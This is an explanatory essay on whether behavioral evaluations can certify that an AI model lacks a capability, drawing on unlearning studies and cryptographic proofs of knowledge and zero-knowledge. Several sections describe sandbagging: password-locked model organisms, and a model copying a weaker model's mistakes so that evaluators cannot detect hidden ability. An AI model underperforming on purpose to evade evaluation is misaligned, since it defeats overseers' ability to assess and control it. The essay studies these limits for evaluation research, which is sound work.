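# Can behavioral evaluations ever certify what a model does not know?

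## What does it mean to certify that a model does not know something?

In a behavioral evaluation, an evaluator sends inputs to an AI model and reaches a verdict from its outputs alone. Developers, government institutes and outside auditors run these evaluations on large language models, often before release, to learn whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. A certificate of absence is a justified statement, with a stated error rate and assumptions, that a model lacks a given piece of knowledge or ability. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have studied what one party can learn from another's answers, and their definitions help determine when an evaluator could issue such a certificate.

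Suppose a model takes WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-way multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to bioweapons, and gets 25 percent right, the score expected from random guessing. Researchers who try to remove knowledge from trained models ("unlearning") aim for this score. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes the ideal unlearned model as one that scores about 25 percent on WMDP-Bio and keeps its general knowledge. An evaluator must then decide whether the model lacks the knowledge or has it but didn't show it.

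In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained two groups of language models from scratch. For one group, they removed documents containing flagged biology terms from the training text, about 8 percent of the total in the main training phase. The other group trained on all the text and then underwent circuit breaking, further training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen topic. Both groups scored similarly low on biology questions. The circuit-broken models did slightly worse on multiple choice, and the filtered models did slightly worse, at chance, when they had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. An evaluator with only these scores could not have told which group was which. The team then trained both groups a little more on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology. The circuit-broken models quickly regained the knowledge, while the filtered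 models' scores did not change.

### Why absence is harder to show than presence

An evaluator can show that a model is able to do something by observing it succeed once. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a completed task "conclusively establishes" the ability. A model has an ability if it succeeds on at least one input, under at least one way of running it. To show that it lacks the ability, an evaluator would have to show that it fails on every input, with every prompt, tool, number of attempts and later modification. A failed attempt rules out only one of these cases.

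Successes can also mislead. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP-Bio, so a model may get a respectable score without knowing any biology. They therefore dropped every question that three other language models could guess from the answer choices alone, leaving 868 questions. Evaluators can solve this ordinary problem of test design by setting tasks too hard to pass by luck, such as writing a working exploit for a software flaw, but no choice of task can ensure that a failure shows a lack of knowledge.

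Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, states the asymmetry as a theorem. He describes an agent by the distinctions it draws. Inputs that the agent cannot tell apart form a group, and the agent gives the same reply to everything in a group. If a model cannot tell two virus strains apart, and an evaluator asks about each strain a question whose right answer differs between them, the model must get at least one wrong. A model that draws every distinction the evaluator draws, and more, can reply as though it drew fewer by treating several groups as one, and its replies will not reveal the distinctions it ignored. Good answers therefore set a lower bound on what the model can distinguish, but bad answers set an upper bound only if the model cooperates.

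The theorem concerns only distinctions, which are necessary for competence but do not guarantee it. It covers models that carry no memory from one question to the next, and it proves that a concealing way of answering exists, but not that a given model could find it. It also does not cover evaluators who alter the model, because fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) produces a different model.

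One could object that the strict form of the asymmetry is too demanding, since evaluators only need to rule out the ways of running a model that somebody will try. Barnett and Thiergart grant this for misuse by people. If evaluators search for dangerous abilities better than attackers can, a failed search is informative. But they doubt that evaluators meet this condition today, and anyone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) is in almost the same position as the evaluator. The argument also doesn't help when the worry is a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester brought out. Still, the objection suggests a workable notion of absence, relative to a searcher with a stated budget.

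### Four explanations of a low score

To certify that a model does not know something, an evaluator has to show that it fails because of ignorance. The evaluator also has to specify whether the model lacks facts, which is what knowledge means in the everyday sense, or the ability to perform a task. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. They lacked the facts but could still use them when the prompt supplied them, so a certificate about the facts would not cover the same model with a search engine attached.

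A low score may also come from poor elicitation. Elicitation is any effort to bring out a model's full ability, by prompting, tools or further training, and it can fall far short. Barnett and Thiergart describe an early example in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a set of memory-overflow flaws in one benchmark. With better supporting software, it exploited 71 percent in a single attempt and all of them in several attempts. The circuit-broken models are another example, since a little unrelated training brought their knowledge back. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) also reports that every unlearned model tested regained at least 8 percentage points on WMDP-Bio under the strongest attack.

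Newer models still have this problem. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) varied the number of tokens (word fragments) a model may read and write while working on a problem. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added about as much on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. The gains varied widely between models, and a larger limit added almost nothing on a software benchmark and a medical one. On a set of hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens. Scores that stop rising with more tokens are better evidence of a real limit on ability than scores that are still rising, but only for the set-up tested, as McFadyen and colleagues caution.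 *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more generally that a claim about ability is really a claim about a testing configuration unless it describes how the ability was elicited.

Sandbagging is strategic underperformance on an evaluation by a model that could do better. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) observes that dangerous-capability evaluations assume the model does its best, and sandbagging breaks that assumption. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied the problem with model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show a behavior so that they know the right answer when they test a detector. These models did badly on chosen tests unless the prompt contained a password. To confirm that the ability was there, the researchers required each model to score at least 10 percentage points higher on one of the tests when given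 the password. Testers without the password could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the harmless ones. An evaluator of a real model also has no password, and nobody can supply one afterwards to show whether the model was sandbagging.

Finally, the test may miss the ability it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats an ability as a construct, the social science term for a theoretical quantity that can't be measured directly. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) warns of "construct underrepresentation", where a test leaves out part of what it is supposed to measure. WMDP-Bio leaves out a lot, since it tests knowledge of facts, and O'Brien and colleagues note that real biological risk may depend on other abilities, such as interpreting images or using tools over many steps. A model that fails WMDP-Bio might therefore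 still be useful in a laboratory.

The explanations can be true at the same time, and they call for different remedies. A larger token budget may fix poor elicitation, but it will not stop a model from withholding answers or fix a test that covers the wrong subject.

### What a certificate of absence has to state

A usable certificate specifies five things: the ability, the scope of inputs, the evaluator's access and budget, the error rate, and the assumptions. The error rate, δ, is an upper bound on the chance that the evaluator certifies any given model that has the ability and satisfies the assumptions. This differs from the chance that a particular certified model has the ability, which also depends on how common the ability was to begin with. A low δ is not enough, since an evaluator who never certifies anything has a δ of zero. One must also know how often the procedure would fail to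 certify a model that lacks the ability.

The biology test shows how much a certificate depends on its assumptions. If a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. On 868 questions, a model that knew more than about 3 percent of the answers would score 25 percent or lower less than one time in twenty. That is a good certificate as far as sampling error goes, but it assumes that the model gives the right answer whenever it knows it. A model that knows all 868 answers can also score 25 percent by deliberately getting three quarters of them wrong, and for that model δ could be as high as 1.

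| Part of the certificate | What it might state in the biology case |
|---|---|
| Ability | Recall of the facts behind the 868 questions, for more than about 3 percent of them |
| Scope of inputs | Multiple-choice questions in English, with no documents in the prompt and no search tool |
| Access and budget | Queries only, one attempt per question, a fixed token limit |
| Error rate | At most 5 percent |
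| Assumptions | The model does its best, guesses at random where it does not know, and undergoes no training after the test |

Published claims of absence tend to be less precise than this. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use) for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing it and described the gaps they found in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They found no definition of severe harm. They could not establish whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few teams or by a company of some 185,000 people. They also asked how long the claim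 would stay valid and how confident the company was in it.

Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model does not reliably act with top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. They also praised the document as unusually explicit for its kind, so most other claims that a model lacks a capability are probably less well supported. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) had stated more generally a year earlier that current tests "are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability".

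### Kinds of access

What an evaluator can conclude depends on the access the developer grants. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe a scale of access. Black-box access means sending queries and reading replies. Grey-box access adds partial views of the model's internal state and permission to fine-tune it on the evaluator's own data. White-box access lets the evaluator view and change all of the model's internal states and fine-tune it with their own training objective, though the weights can stay on the developer's servers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "white-box" in a stronger sense, for access to the full description of the model, including its weights. It adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers fine-tuning as well as material about the model, such as training data, source code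 and logs. Because the two papers use different labels, it is safer to state whether an evaluator can query the model, fine-tune it, access its weights or access its training record.

Each kind of access helps evaluators test different explanations of a low score. Fine-tuning distinguished the circuit-broken models from the filtered ones. The training record would have done so without any test, because it shows what each model was trained on. In practice, outside evaluators have mostly been limited to queries. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, they rarely if ever receive training data or access to model internals. They also have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

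### Limits on computation

An evaluator who holds a model's weights has, in one sense, everything there is to know about it, but there may be no way to work out from them, in a reasonable time, whether the model knows a particular thing. Cryptographers make "reasonable time" precise by calling an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length *n* (polynomial time). At *n* = 100, an algorithm that takes *n*³ steps needs a million steps, whereas trying every string of 100 bits takes 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, which no computer will finish.

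A probability is negligible if, as *n* grows, it eventually falls below 1/*n*ᶜ for every fixed power *c*. The chance of guessing an *n*-bit password, 1/2ⁿ, is negligible, but 1/*n*¹⁰, though small, is not. The definition is this strict so that a negligible chance stays negligible even when an efficient evaluator repeats an experiment as often as it can, which is only polynomially many times.

With these two notions one can state what it means for two things to look alike to everybody with realistic means. Let X and Y be two sources of data, for instance transcripts (full records of queries and replies) from a model with an ability and from a model without it. A distinguisher D is an algorithm that reads a sample and outputs 1 or 0. X and Y are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient D, the difference

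|Pr[D(X) = 1] − Pr[D(Y) = 1]|

is negligible. Let the output 1 stand for "issue the certificate". If the transcripts of the two models are indistinguishable, any efficient evaluator who judges by them will certify the able model almost exactly as often as the ignorant one. An evaluator who passes 95 percent of ignorant models of this kind then has an error rate δ of about 95 percent.

Whether such pairs of sources exist depends on whether some problems are easy in one direction and hard in the other. An efficient algorithm can compute a one-way function, but no efficient algorithm can reverse it on a random input with more than negligible probability. Multiplication of two large primes is the standard candidate. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 is easy, but finding the factors of 8,633 takes some trial and error. With 300-digit primes, a laptop can still do the multiplication instantly,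 while trying possible divisors one by one would take longer than the age of the universe. Faster factoring methods exist, but nobody has found a polynomial-time one for ordinary computers or proved that there is none. Results that rest on one-way functions are therefore conditional on such functions existing.

Factoring also illustrates why it is easier to show that a model knows something than to show that it does not. The two primes are a witness, meaning information that makes a statement easy to check. If a model outputs them, anyone can confirm by multiplying that it has produced the right answer. But a reply of "I don't know" does not show that the model cannot produce the primes, and the evaluator, who cannot factor the number, has no independent way to find out whether it can.

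"Polynomial" and "negligible" describe what happens as *n* grows without limit, but a language model under evaluation has one fixed size. For a single model, the definitions therefore need specific limits on the number of queries, the computing time, and the advantage over guessing. The certificate should state these limits under the evaluator's budget and the error rate.

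## When does a machine count as knowing something or being able to do it?

A model that prints the factors of a number clearly knows them, but cryptographers needed a definition for a harder case, in which a machine does not output the secret and only answers questions that would be very hard to answer without the secret. They call this machine the prover. The verifier questions the prover and decides whether to accept, and corresponds to the evaluator of an AI model.

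*On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992) defines knowledge by what an outsider could get out of the machine. A prover knows a witness if an efficient program, called a knowledge extractor, can output the witness by using the prover as an oracle, which means sending it messages and reading its replies without looking inside. The extractor can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and send a different message, which an ordinary questioner can't do. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Computational Power* (Yung, 1990) gives the reason for treating extraction as knowledge. The extractor and the prover together carry out a feasible computation, so the prover could run it alone and obtain the witness.

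### How a proof of knowledge works

Bellare and Goldreich's example uses two graphs, G₁ and G₂, each a set of points joined by lines. The witness is a relabelling of the points that turns one graph into the other. The prover scrambles the labels of G₁ at random and sends the result, H, to the verifier, which picks G₁ or G₂ at random. The prover must then show a relabelling that turns the chosen graph into H.

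A prover with the witness can always answer, but one without it can still succeed half the time by guessing which graph the verifier will pick and scrambling that one. If a prover can answer both requests for the same H, the extractor can get both answers and combine them into a mapping from G₁ through H to G₂, which is the witness.

The knowledge error, κ, is the chance that the verifier accepts a prover that does not know the witness. Here it is 1/2. Repeating the protocol *m* times reduces the error to about κᵐ, or about one in a million after 20 rounds.

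The full definition has two conditions. Some prover must be able to convince the verifier every time. There must also be a single extractor that works for every prover and every problem *x* that has a witness. If a prover convinces the verifier with probability *p*, and *p* is greater than κ, this extractor must output a witness within an expected number of steps of at most

|x|ᶜ / (p − κ),

where |x| is the length of the problem and *c* is a constant. The extractor may therefore take longer with a prover that rarely convinces. Earlier definitions required nothing for such provers, which caused trouble in larger protocols. Suppose a program decrypts a message only for people who prove that they already know its contents. If someone passes that proof only occasionally, the designer still needs to know that the program gave nothing away on those occasions.

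Suppose a variant has four possible requests, and correct answers to any two of them for the same opening message reveal the witness. A prover without the witness can prepare for one request, so κ = 0.25. Let |x|ᶜ be 1,000. The last column below uses an equivalent version of the definition, in which the extractor always runs in expected polynomial time but may output a failure symbol instead of the witness.

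| Chance of convincing the verifier, *p* | Bound on expected steps | Chance of extraction in the equivalent version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1,000 / 0.50 = 2,000 | at least 0.50 |
| 0.26 | 1,000 / 0.01 = 100,000 | at least 0.01 |
| 0.25 | no bound, since *p* is not greater than κ | at least 0 |

The first prover might answer three of the four requests every time. The second might answer two of the four after 4 percent of its opening messages and one after the rest, so it answers 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.25 = 0.26 of all requests. The extractor has to try about 25 of its opening messages to find one that reveals the witness. The definition guarantees nothing about the third prover.

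### Why a failed extraction does not show ignorance

A prover that has the witness but refuses every request has a *p* of 0, as does a prover that refuses because it lacks the witness. A prover with the witness could also answer one request in four and have a *p* of exactly 0.25. The definition credits provers that succeed but supports no conclusion about those that decline. Bellare and Goldreich deliberately defined it this way to capture the knowledge "demonstrated by the interaction and not merely the knowledge of the prover", which is why they do not give the extractor the prover's private inputs.

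A failed extraction can still prove something about the prover's behavior. Goldreich's *Strong Proofs of Knowledge* describes an extractor for a protocol in which the prover claims to know a route that visits every point of a graph once and returns to the start. The protocol has *n* rounds, each with two possible requests, and the extractor tries both. If it finds no route, the prover had at most one chance in 2ⁿ of convincing the verifier. But a prover that knows a route and refuses to reveal it could also produce this result.

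Reversing the definition, so that a machine is ignorant if no efficient extractor can get the witness out of it, does not give a workable definition of ignorance. If the extractor has to work for every problem, as Bellare and Goldreich require, a silent machine with the witness in its memory would count as ignorant whenever the witness is hard to find. If the extractor only has to work for one problem, no machine would ever count as ignorant, because a short program with the witness written into it would qualify as an extractor.

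### When the extractor does the work itself

That short program also shows how a successful extraction can mislead. An extractor can find the factors of 8,633 by trying small divisors until it reaches 89. It would succeed with any prover or with none, so its success is not evidence about the machine it was using.

Bellare and Goldreich's own proofs rely on such a search in extreme cases. In one version of the graph protocol, the verifier makes *t* requests at once, so there are 2ᵗ possible combinations. If a prover can answer only one combination, the extractor has no second answer to chain with the first, so it finds the witness by exhaustive search. The time bound allows this because *p* is only 1/2ᵗ. The definition still credits the prover with knowledge, though the extractor does nearly all the computation needed to find the witness.

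Extraction is therefore informative only if the extractor does much better with the machine than without it. An evaluator of language models can check this by running the same procedure on a model known to lack the information, such as one of the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained. The check matters most when extraction involves fine-tuning, which can teach a model new facts as well as bring out facts it already knows.

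### From knowing to being able

A witness applies to one fixed problem, but most dangerous capabilities are abilities to solve many problems of the same kind. Yung's paper begins with an imaginary case in which the US National Security Agency announces that it has a fast factoring method but doesn't reveal the method. To test the claim, a verifier could send *k* random numbers of a given size and accept if the agency factors at least three quarters of them. (Yung's full protocol also keeps the factors hidden.) A prover that can factor at most half of such numbers passes with probability at most e^(−k/16). For 160 numbers, this bound is about 1 in 22,000.

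This error rate covers only the mistake of crediting a prover with an ability it lacks. There is no matching bound on the chance that a capable prover fails, because it can fail deliberately. Yung also has to assume that factoring is hard for ordinary machines.

*Proving Computational Ability*, by Bellare and Goldreich, drops that assumption and defines ability through an extractor, with the same bound on expected steps. The extractor solves a class of problems if it can use the prover to solve one of several random problems it is given. It strongly solves the class if it can do this when given only a single random problem.

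Their example is a one-way permutation, a one-way function from *n*-bit strings to *n*-bit strings in which no two inputs give the same output. The verifier sends a random string *v*, and the prover must find the input that produces *v*. Suppose a prover can do this for only a tenth of all strings, always the same ones. It passes with probability 0.1, and an extractor that can keep drawing new strings needs about ten to get one that the prover can invert. The prover's success demonstrates an ability to solve the problem for random strings, but the prover usually can't help an extractor that has to invert one particular string.

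In a stricter test, the verifier sends 2*n* random strings and accepts only if the prover inverts them all. With *n* = 100, a prover that could invert only half of all strings would pass with probability 1/2²⁰⁰. Bellare and Goldreich prove that this test demonstrates a strong ability, namely to invert at least one string in any random batch of 2*n*.

Whether a model succeeds in only some cases or in nearly all of them affects the risk it poses. A model that can exploit one software flaw in ten is useful to an attacker who will take any target, but much less useful to one who needs to break into a particular system. A claim that a model lacks an ability should therefore specify whether the model fails in every case or only in some.

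Ability also depends on the distribution of inputs, meaning how often each problem comes up. A prover that inverts random strings may fail on strings chosen another way. Bellare and Goldreich write that this dependence "seems inevitable", though they also define a distribution-free version. In that version, the same verifier and extractor work for any distribution, but both must be able to sample from it. Evaluators of language models often can't sample from the distribution they care about, because they don't know which problems future users will bring.

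### Hidden factual knowledge in language models

These definitions come from protocols that have been proven to have an extractor. A benchmark such as WMDP-Bio has no such proof, so researchers have had to develop other accounts of what a language model knows.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) defines knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. A scoring function uses the model to give each candidate answer a number. The model's knowledge of a fact is the fraction of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher. External scoring functions use only the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs, while internal ones can use its intermediate computations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal function ranks answers better than every external one by a clear margin.

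The team tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. They asked roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They used another language model to grade the answers, and added the true answer if it had not come up. Their internal scoring function was a probe, a simple linear classifier that estimates from the model's internal state whether an answer is correct. They trained the probe on separate questions so that it could not learn the tested facts and supply the answers itself.

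The probe beat the best of three external methods for every model and every type of question, by 40 percent on average. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76 percent. Ranking by output probability got three of eight pairs right, while the probe got all eight.

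For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2 percent when counting only questions where the model never gave a correct answer in any wording and assigned the true answer a probability below 1 percent. Nobody had trained these models to hide anything. If a perfect ranking counts as knowledge, an evaluator who took 1,000 failures as proof of ignorance would have been wrong about these facts.

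The method cannot show absence in the same way. Gekhman and colleagues note that one successful internal function is enough to show that hidden knowledge exists, but that the space of possible functions is vast. A low score may mean only that the probe was too simple. Searching every possible function would not help, because some of them rank the answers correctly without using any information from the model. Anyone claiming absence would have to specify a limited class of functions, such as linear probes trained on other facts, and the claim would hold only for that class.

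### Changing how the question is asked

Some of this hidden knowledge may come out when models are questioned differently. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off, mostly on simple factual questions that needed no working out. With up to 100 attempts per question, reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions that Qwen3-32B got right at least once on one of the two question sets. Even meaningless text helped Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated many times, its accuracy was 26.2 percent on one set, compared with 20.6 percent without reasoning, and 55.4 percent on the other, compared with 45.7 percent.

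In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use only models' replies to distinguish storing a fact from recalling it. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. By their definition, a model encodes a fact if it can supply the answer in at least one of two tasks that begin with the original passage, cut off just before the answer. It knows the fact only if it can answer all four differently worded questions about it. A task or question counts as answered correctly only if more than half of the gradable replies are right.

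GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without reasoning they could not recall 25 to 33 percent. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall without it. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may often bring out knowledge that seems visible only from inside a model.

The two definitions differ in how hard it is to show that a model lacks a fact. A model does not "know" a fact if it fails any of the four questions, so this is easy to show. That offers little reassurance if the fact is dangerous, since another prompt may retrieve it. Showing that the model has not encoded the fact would be more reassuring, but would require failure in every context that might prompt recall, and the researchers tested only two. They acknowledge that their tasks may miss facts that a model has encoded.

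### Succeeding when the model tries

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin start from a philosophical account of human ability in which a person can do something if they would succeed if they tried. They propose that a language model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. These conditions include the prompt and the method of sampling replies.

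A model "tries" to add, in the sense used here, if addition is the best explanation of its output, and this does not require intentions. Harding and Sharadin suggest a test with two parts. The answer should change when the question changes from 23 + 34 to 24 + 34, and it should stay the same when 23 + 34 is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". If a model says 57 because the prompt told it to give that answer to every question, it fails the first part, so its correct answer to 23 + 34 is no evidence that it can add.

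Harding and Sharadin separate competence from performance, and state that "a performance failure does not entail the absence of an underlying competence". But their evaluation procedure does allow a negative verdict. The evaluator asks the model many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs where the model was not trying, and checks whether the rest are reliably successful. If they are not under any set of conditions, the evaluator concludes that the model lacks the capability.

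This verdict is open to the same doubt as other claims of absence, because an evaluator can test only some of the possible conditions. Discarding the non-attempts also discards the evidence about a model that declines. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions. They also consider a model trained so thoroughly that no prompt could make it try to produce hate speech. Intuitively, the training has removed the ability, but it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They mention that a possible fix is to count only actions the model is reasonably likely to take.

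A sandbagging model can also appear to try. Suppose a model always gives the correct sum plus one. It answers 58 to 23 + 34, 59 to 24 + 34, and 58 again when the first question is reworded. It passes both parts of the test for trying and gets every answer wrong. An evaluator might notice this pattern and conclude that "add, then add one" explains the outputs better. The pattern would be much harder to notice if the model made a weaker model's mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit. Harding and Sharadin accept that behavior cannot settle which explanation is best, and that evaluators may have to examine the model's internal workings.

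Requiring reliability creates another difficulty for safety claims. In a test where guessing never works, a prover that succeeds one time in a hundred still counts as knowing under Bellare and Goldreich's definition, though the extractor takes longer. By Harding and Sharadin's standard, a model with that success rate may lack the capability. But one success in a hundred may be enough for an attacker who can easily check whether an exploit works. Harding and Sharadin allow for this by letting the required reliability depend on the capability, and they note that a single success may be a concern for some harmful capabilities.

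## Can a model that knows answer exactly like one that does not?

Cryptographers came to this question from the opposite side, because they wanted a prover to convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To do this, they needed an exact definition of revealing nothing else. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff called such proofs zero-knowledge in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985), and their 1989 journal version contains the full definitions. A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier could, on its own and in a reasonable time, have produced everything it saw in the conversation.

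Gaining knowledge in this sense means becoming able to compute more than before. Goldreich and Petrank (1997) give two examples in *Quantifying Knowledge Complexity*. If Alice sends Bob a string of random bits, he gains nothing, because he could have tossed the coins himself. If Bob has a large number and Alice sends him its prime factors, he gains a lot. The number determines its factors, so her message contains nothing new in the information-theoretic sense, but Bob could not have worked them out.

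### The graph protocol and its simulator

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991) proved in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that the graph protocol from the previous section, a standard example, is zero-knowledge. In each round, the prover sends H, a randomly relabelled copy of G₁. The verifier then chooses G₁ or G₂, and the prover sends a relabelling that turns the chosen graph into H. Two graphs are called isomorphic if one can be relabelled to give the other.

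Suppose G₁ has four points and the lines 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, while G₂ has the lines 2–4, 4–1 and 1–3. The secret relabelling maps 1, 2, 3, 4 to 2, 4, 1, 3. The prover picks a scramble that maps 1, 2, 3, 4 to 3, 1, 4, 2 and applies it to G₁, so H has the lines 3–1, 1–4 and 4–2. If the verifier asks about G₁, the prover sends the scramble. If the verifier asks about G₂, the prover sends the combined relabelling that undoes the secret one and then applies the scramble, mapping 1, 2, 3, 4 to 4, 3, 2, 1. Either answer alone is a random shuffle of the labels, but both together would reveal the secret.

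Anyone can find the relabelling for four points. The search is harder for large graphs, though perhaps not very hard. *Deterministic n^O(log n) Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (2026) gives a method whose running time grows faster than any fixed power of *n* but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. The protocol would still be zero-knowledge if the search were easy, but nobody would need it.

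If the graphs are not isomorphic, H can match at most one of them, so a cheating prover again fails each round with probability at least one half.

To prove that the verifier learns nothing, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson construct a simulator, an efficient program that produces the same kind of transcript without the secret. The simulator guesses which graph the verifier will ask about, scrambles that graph, and passes the result to the verifier's program as H. If the guess is right, the simulator already has the answer and records the round. If the guess is wrong, it discards the attempt, resets the verifier's program to the start of the round and tries again.

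A random scramble of G₁ looks exactly like a random scramble of G₂, because the graphs are isomorphic. H therefore doesn't reveal the simulator's guess, and each guess is right half the time. The simulator needs two attempts per round on average, or 60 for 30 rounds, and its transcripts have exactly the same distribution as real ones. Since anyone could make such transcripts without the secret, seeing a real one doesn't help anyone find it.

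A simulator has to exist for every efficient verifier, including those that break the rules. Goldwasser and colleagues show why with a protocol about squares. A number is a square modulo *x* if it has the same remainder as some whole number's square when divided by *x*. To show that *y* is not a square modulo *x*, the prover identifies the squares in a list from the verifier. An honest verifier builds the list from squares it made itself, multiplying some of them by *y*, so it knows every answer in advance and learns nothing. A cheating verifier could put 42 on the list and find out whether 42 is a square, which it may have had no feasible way to determine. Evaluators of AI models are in the cheating verifier's position because they can ask anything. A model that hides an ability has to keep it hidden whatever they ask, including questions its developer did not expect.

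### Perfect, statistical and computational versions

The simulator's transcripts must resemble the real ones closely enough that a distinguisher cannot reliably tell them apart. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the distinguisher as a judge whose verdict must be "meaningless", or essentially uncorrelated with where the samples came from. Different limits on the judge give three versions of zero-knowledge.

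| Version | Number of samples | Judge's time | Two sources that are alike in this sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Any | Unlimited | Real and simulated transcripts of the graph protocol |
| Statistical | Polynomial | Unlimited | Random *n*-bit strings, and the same but with all ones in place of all zeros |
| Computational | Polynomial | Polynomial | Encryptions of 0 and encryptions of 1 |

With 100-bit strings, the judge in the second row would need about 10³⁰ samples before it could expect to see a string that comes up more often in one source than in the other. A judge with unlimited time could decrypt the encryptions in the third row and always tell them apart, but no efficient judge can tell them apart.

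The computational version is the weakest but by far the most widely applicable. Goldreich and colleagues proved that if one-way functions exist, every statement with an easily checked witness has a computational zero-knowledge proof. The perfect and statistical versions almost certainly don't cover all such statements, since this would contradict a widely held belief in complexity theory.

### From proving knowledge to hiding it

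By the end of the zero-knowledge graph protocol, the verifier is almost certain that the graphs are isomorphic and that the prover has the relabelling. A sandbagging model has to appear ignorant, so the protocol is of no use to it, but the reasoning about the simulator still applies. If a program without the secret can produce the same transcripts, those transcripts are no evidence that their source has the secret.

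The simulator can rewind the verifier to an earlier point and try again, which a model under evaluation cannot do. Zero-knowledge proofs depend on this ability. If a program without the secret could answer a live verifier, passing the test would not prove that a program knew the secret. These protocols therefore need conversations that are hard to fake live but easy to fake as a recording.

A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, can answer exactly like one that lacks the knowledge, even in a live exchange. Suppose one model stores the factors of a 600-digit number and another does not. If both reply "I don't know" to every question, their transcripts are identical, and neither needs any cryptography. A sandbagging model could be more convincing if it reproduced the right and wrong answers of a weaker model. This takes more skill, but it still doesn't require making the evaluator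 believe anything false about mathematics.

### The indistinguishability lemma

Let K be a model with some ability and I a machine without it. Let E be an efficient evaluator, which may toss coins and choose each question based on earlier replies. Write T(E, K) and T(E, I) for the full transcripts of E's sessions with K and I, including the coin tosses. Let V be an efficient rule that takes a transcript and outputs 1 if the evaluator should certify that the ability is absent.

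**Lemma.** If T(E, K) and T(E, I) are computationally indistinguishable for every efficient E, then for every efficient E and V the difference

|Pr[V(T(E, K)) = 1] − Pr[V(T(E, I)) = 1]|

is negligible.

**Proof.** V reads a transcript, runs in polynomial time and outputs 1 or 0, so it is itself a distinguisher. If the difference were not negligible, V would tell the two kinds of transcript apart, which contradicts the assumption. ∎

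The proof is short because the definition covers every efficient judge, and the evaluator is one of them. If we replace "efficient" with a stated budget and "negligible" with a number ε, the chance of wrongly certifying K and the chance of wrongly refusing to certify I add up to at least 1 − ε. Tossing a coin without talking to the model would give a total of 1.

The lemma also limits how much a test can change an evaluator's mind. Suppose an evaluator knows that a model is either K or I and initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is K. If the two produce identically distributed transcripts, that probability should still be 10 percent after any number of questions. Evidence from outside the test could change it. For instance, a record showing that the model was trained on the relevant papers would make K more likely.

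Repeating the test doesn't help much either. Goldwasser and colleagues note that, under their definition, a judge with polynomially many samples does no better than a judge with one. If we replace K's transcripts with I's one session at a time, each replacement changes the chance of certification by at most ε, so the advantage over *k* sessions that each start afresh is at most *k*ε. If ε is one in a million, a thousand sessions give an advantage of at most one in a thousand, provided that the bound ε also holds for evaluators with enough time to run them all.

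All this holds only if the transcripts are indistinguishable, which a real model may not achieve. The transcript must also include everything the evaluator can observe. Goldreich and colleagues point out that in practice one party might learn something from how long the other takes to reply. If a model works out the right answer before giving a wrong one, it may take longer than a model that doesn't know, and an evaluator who times the replies could notice.

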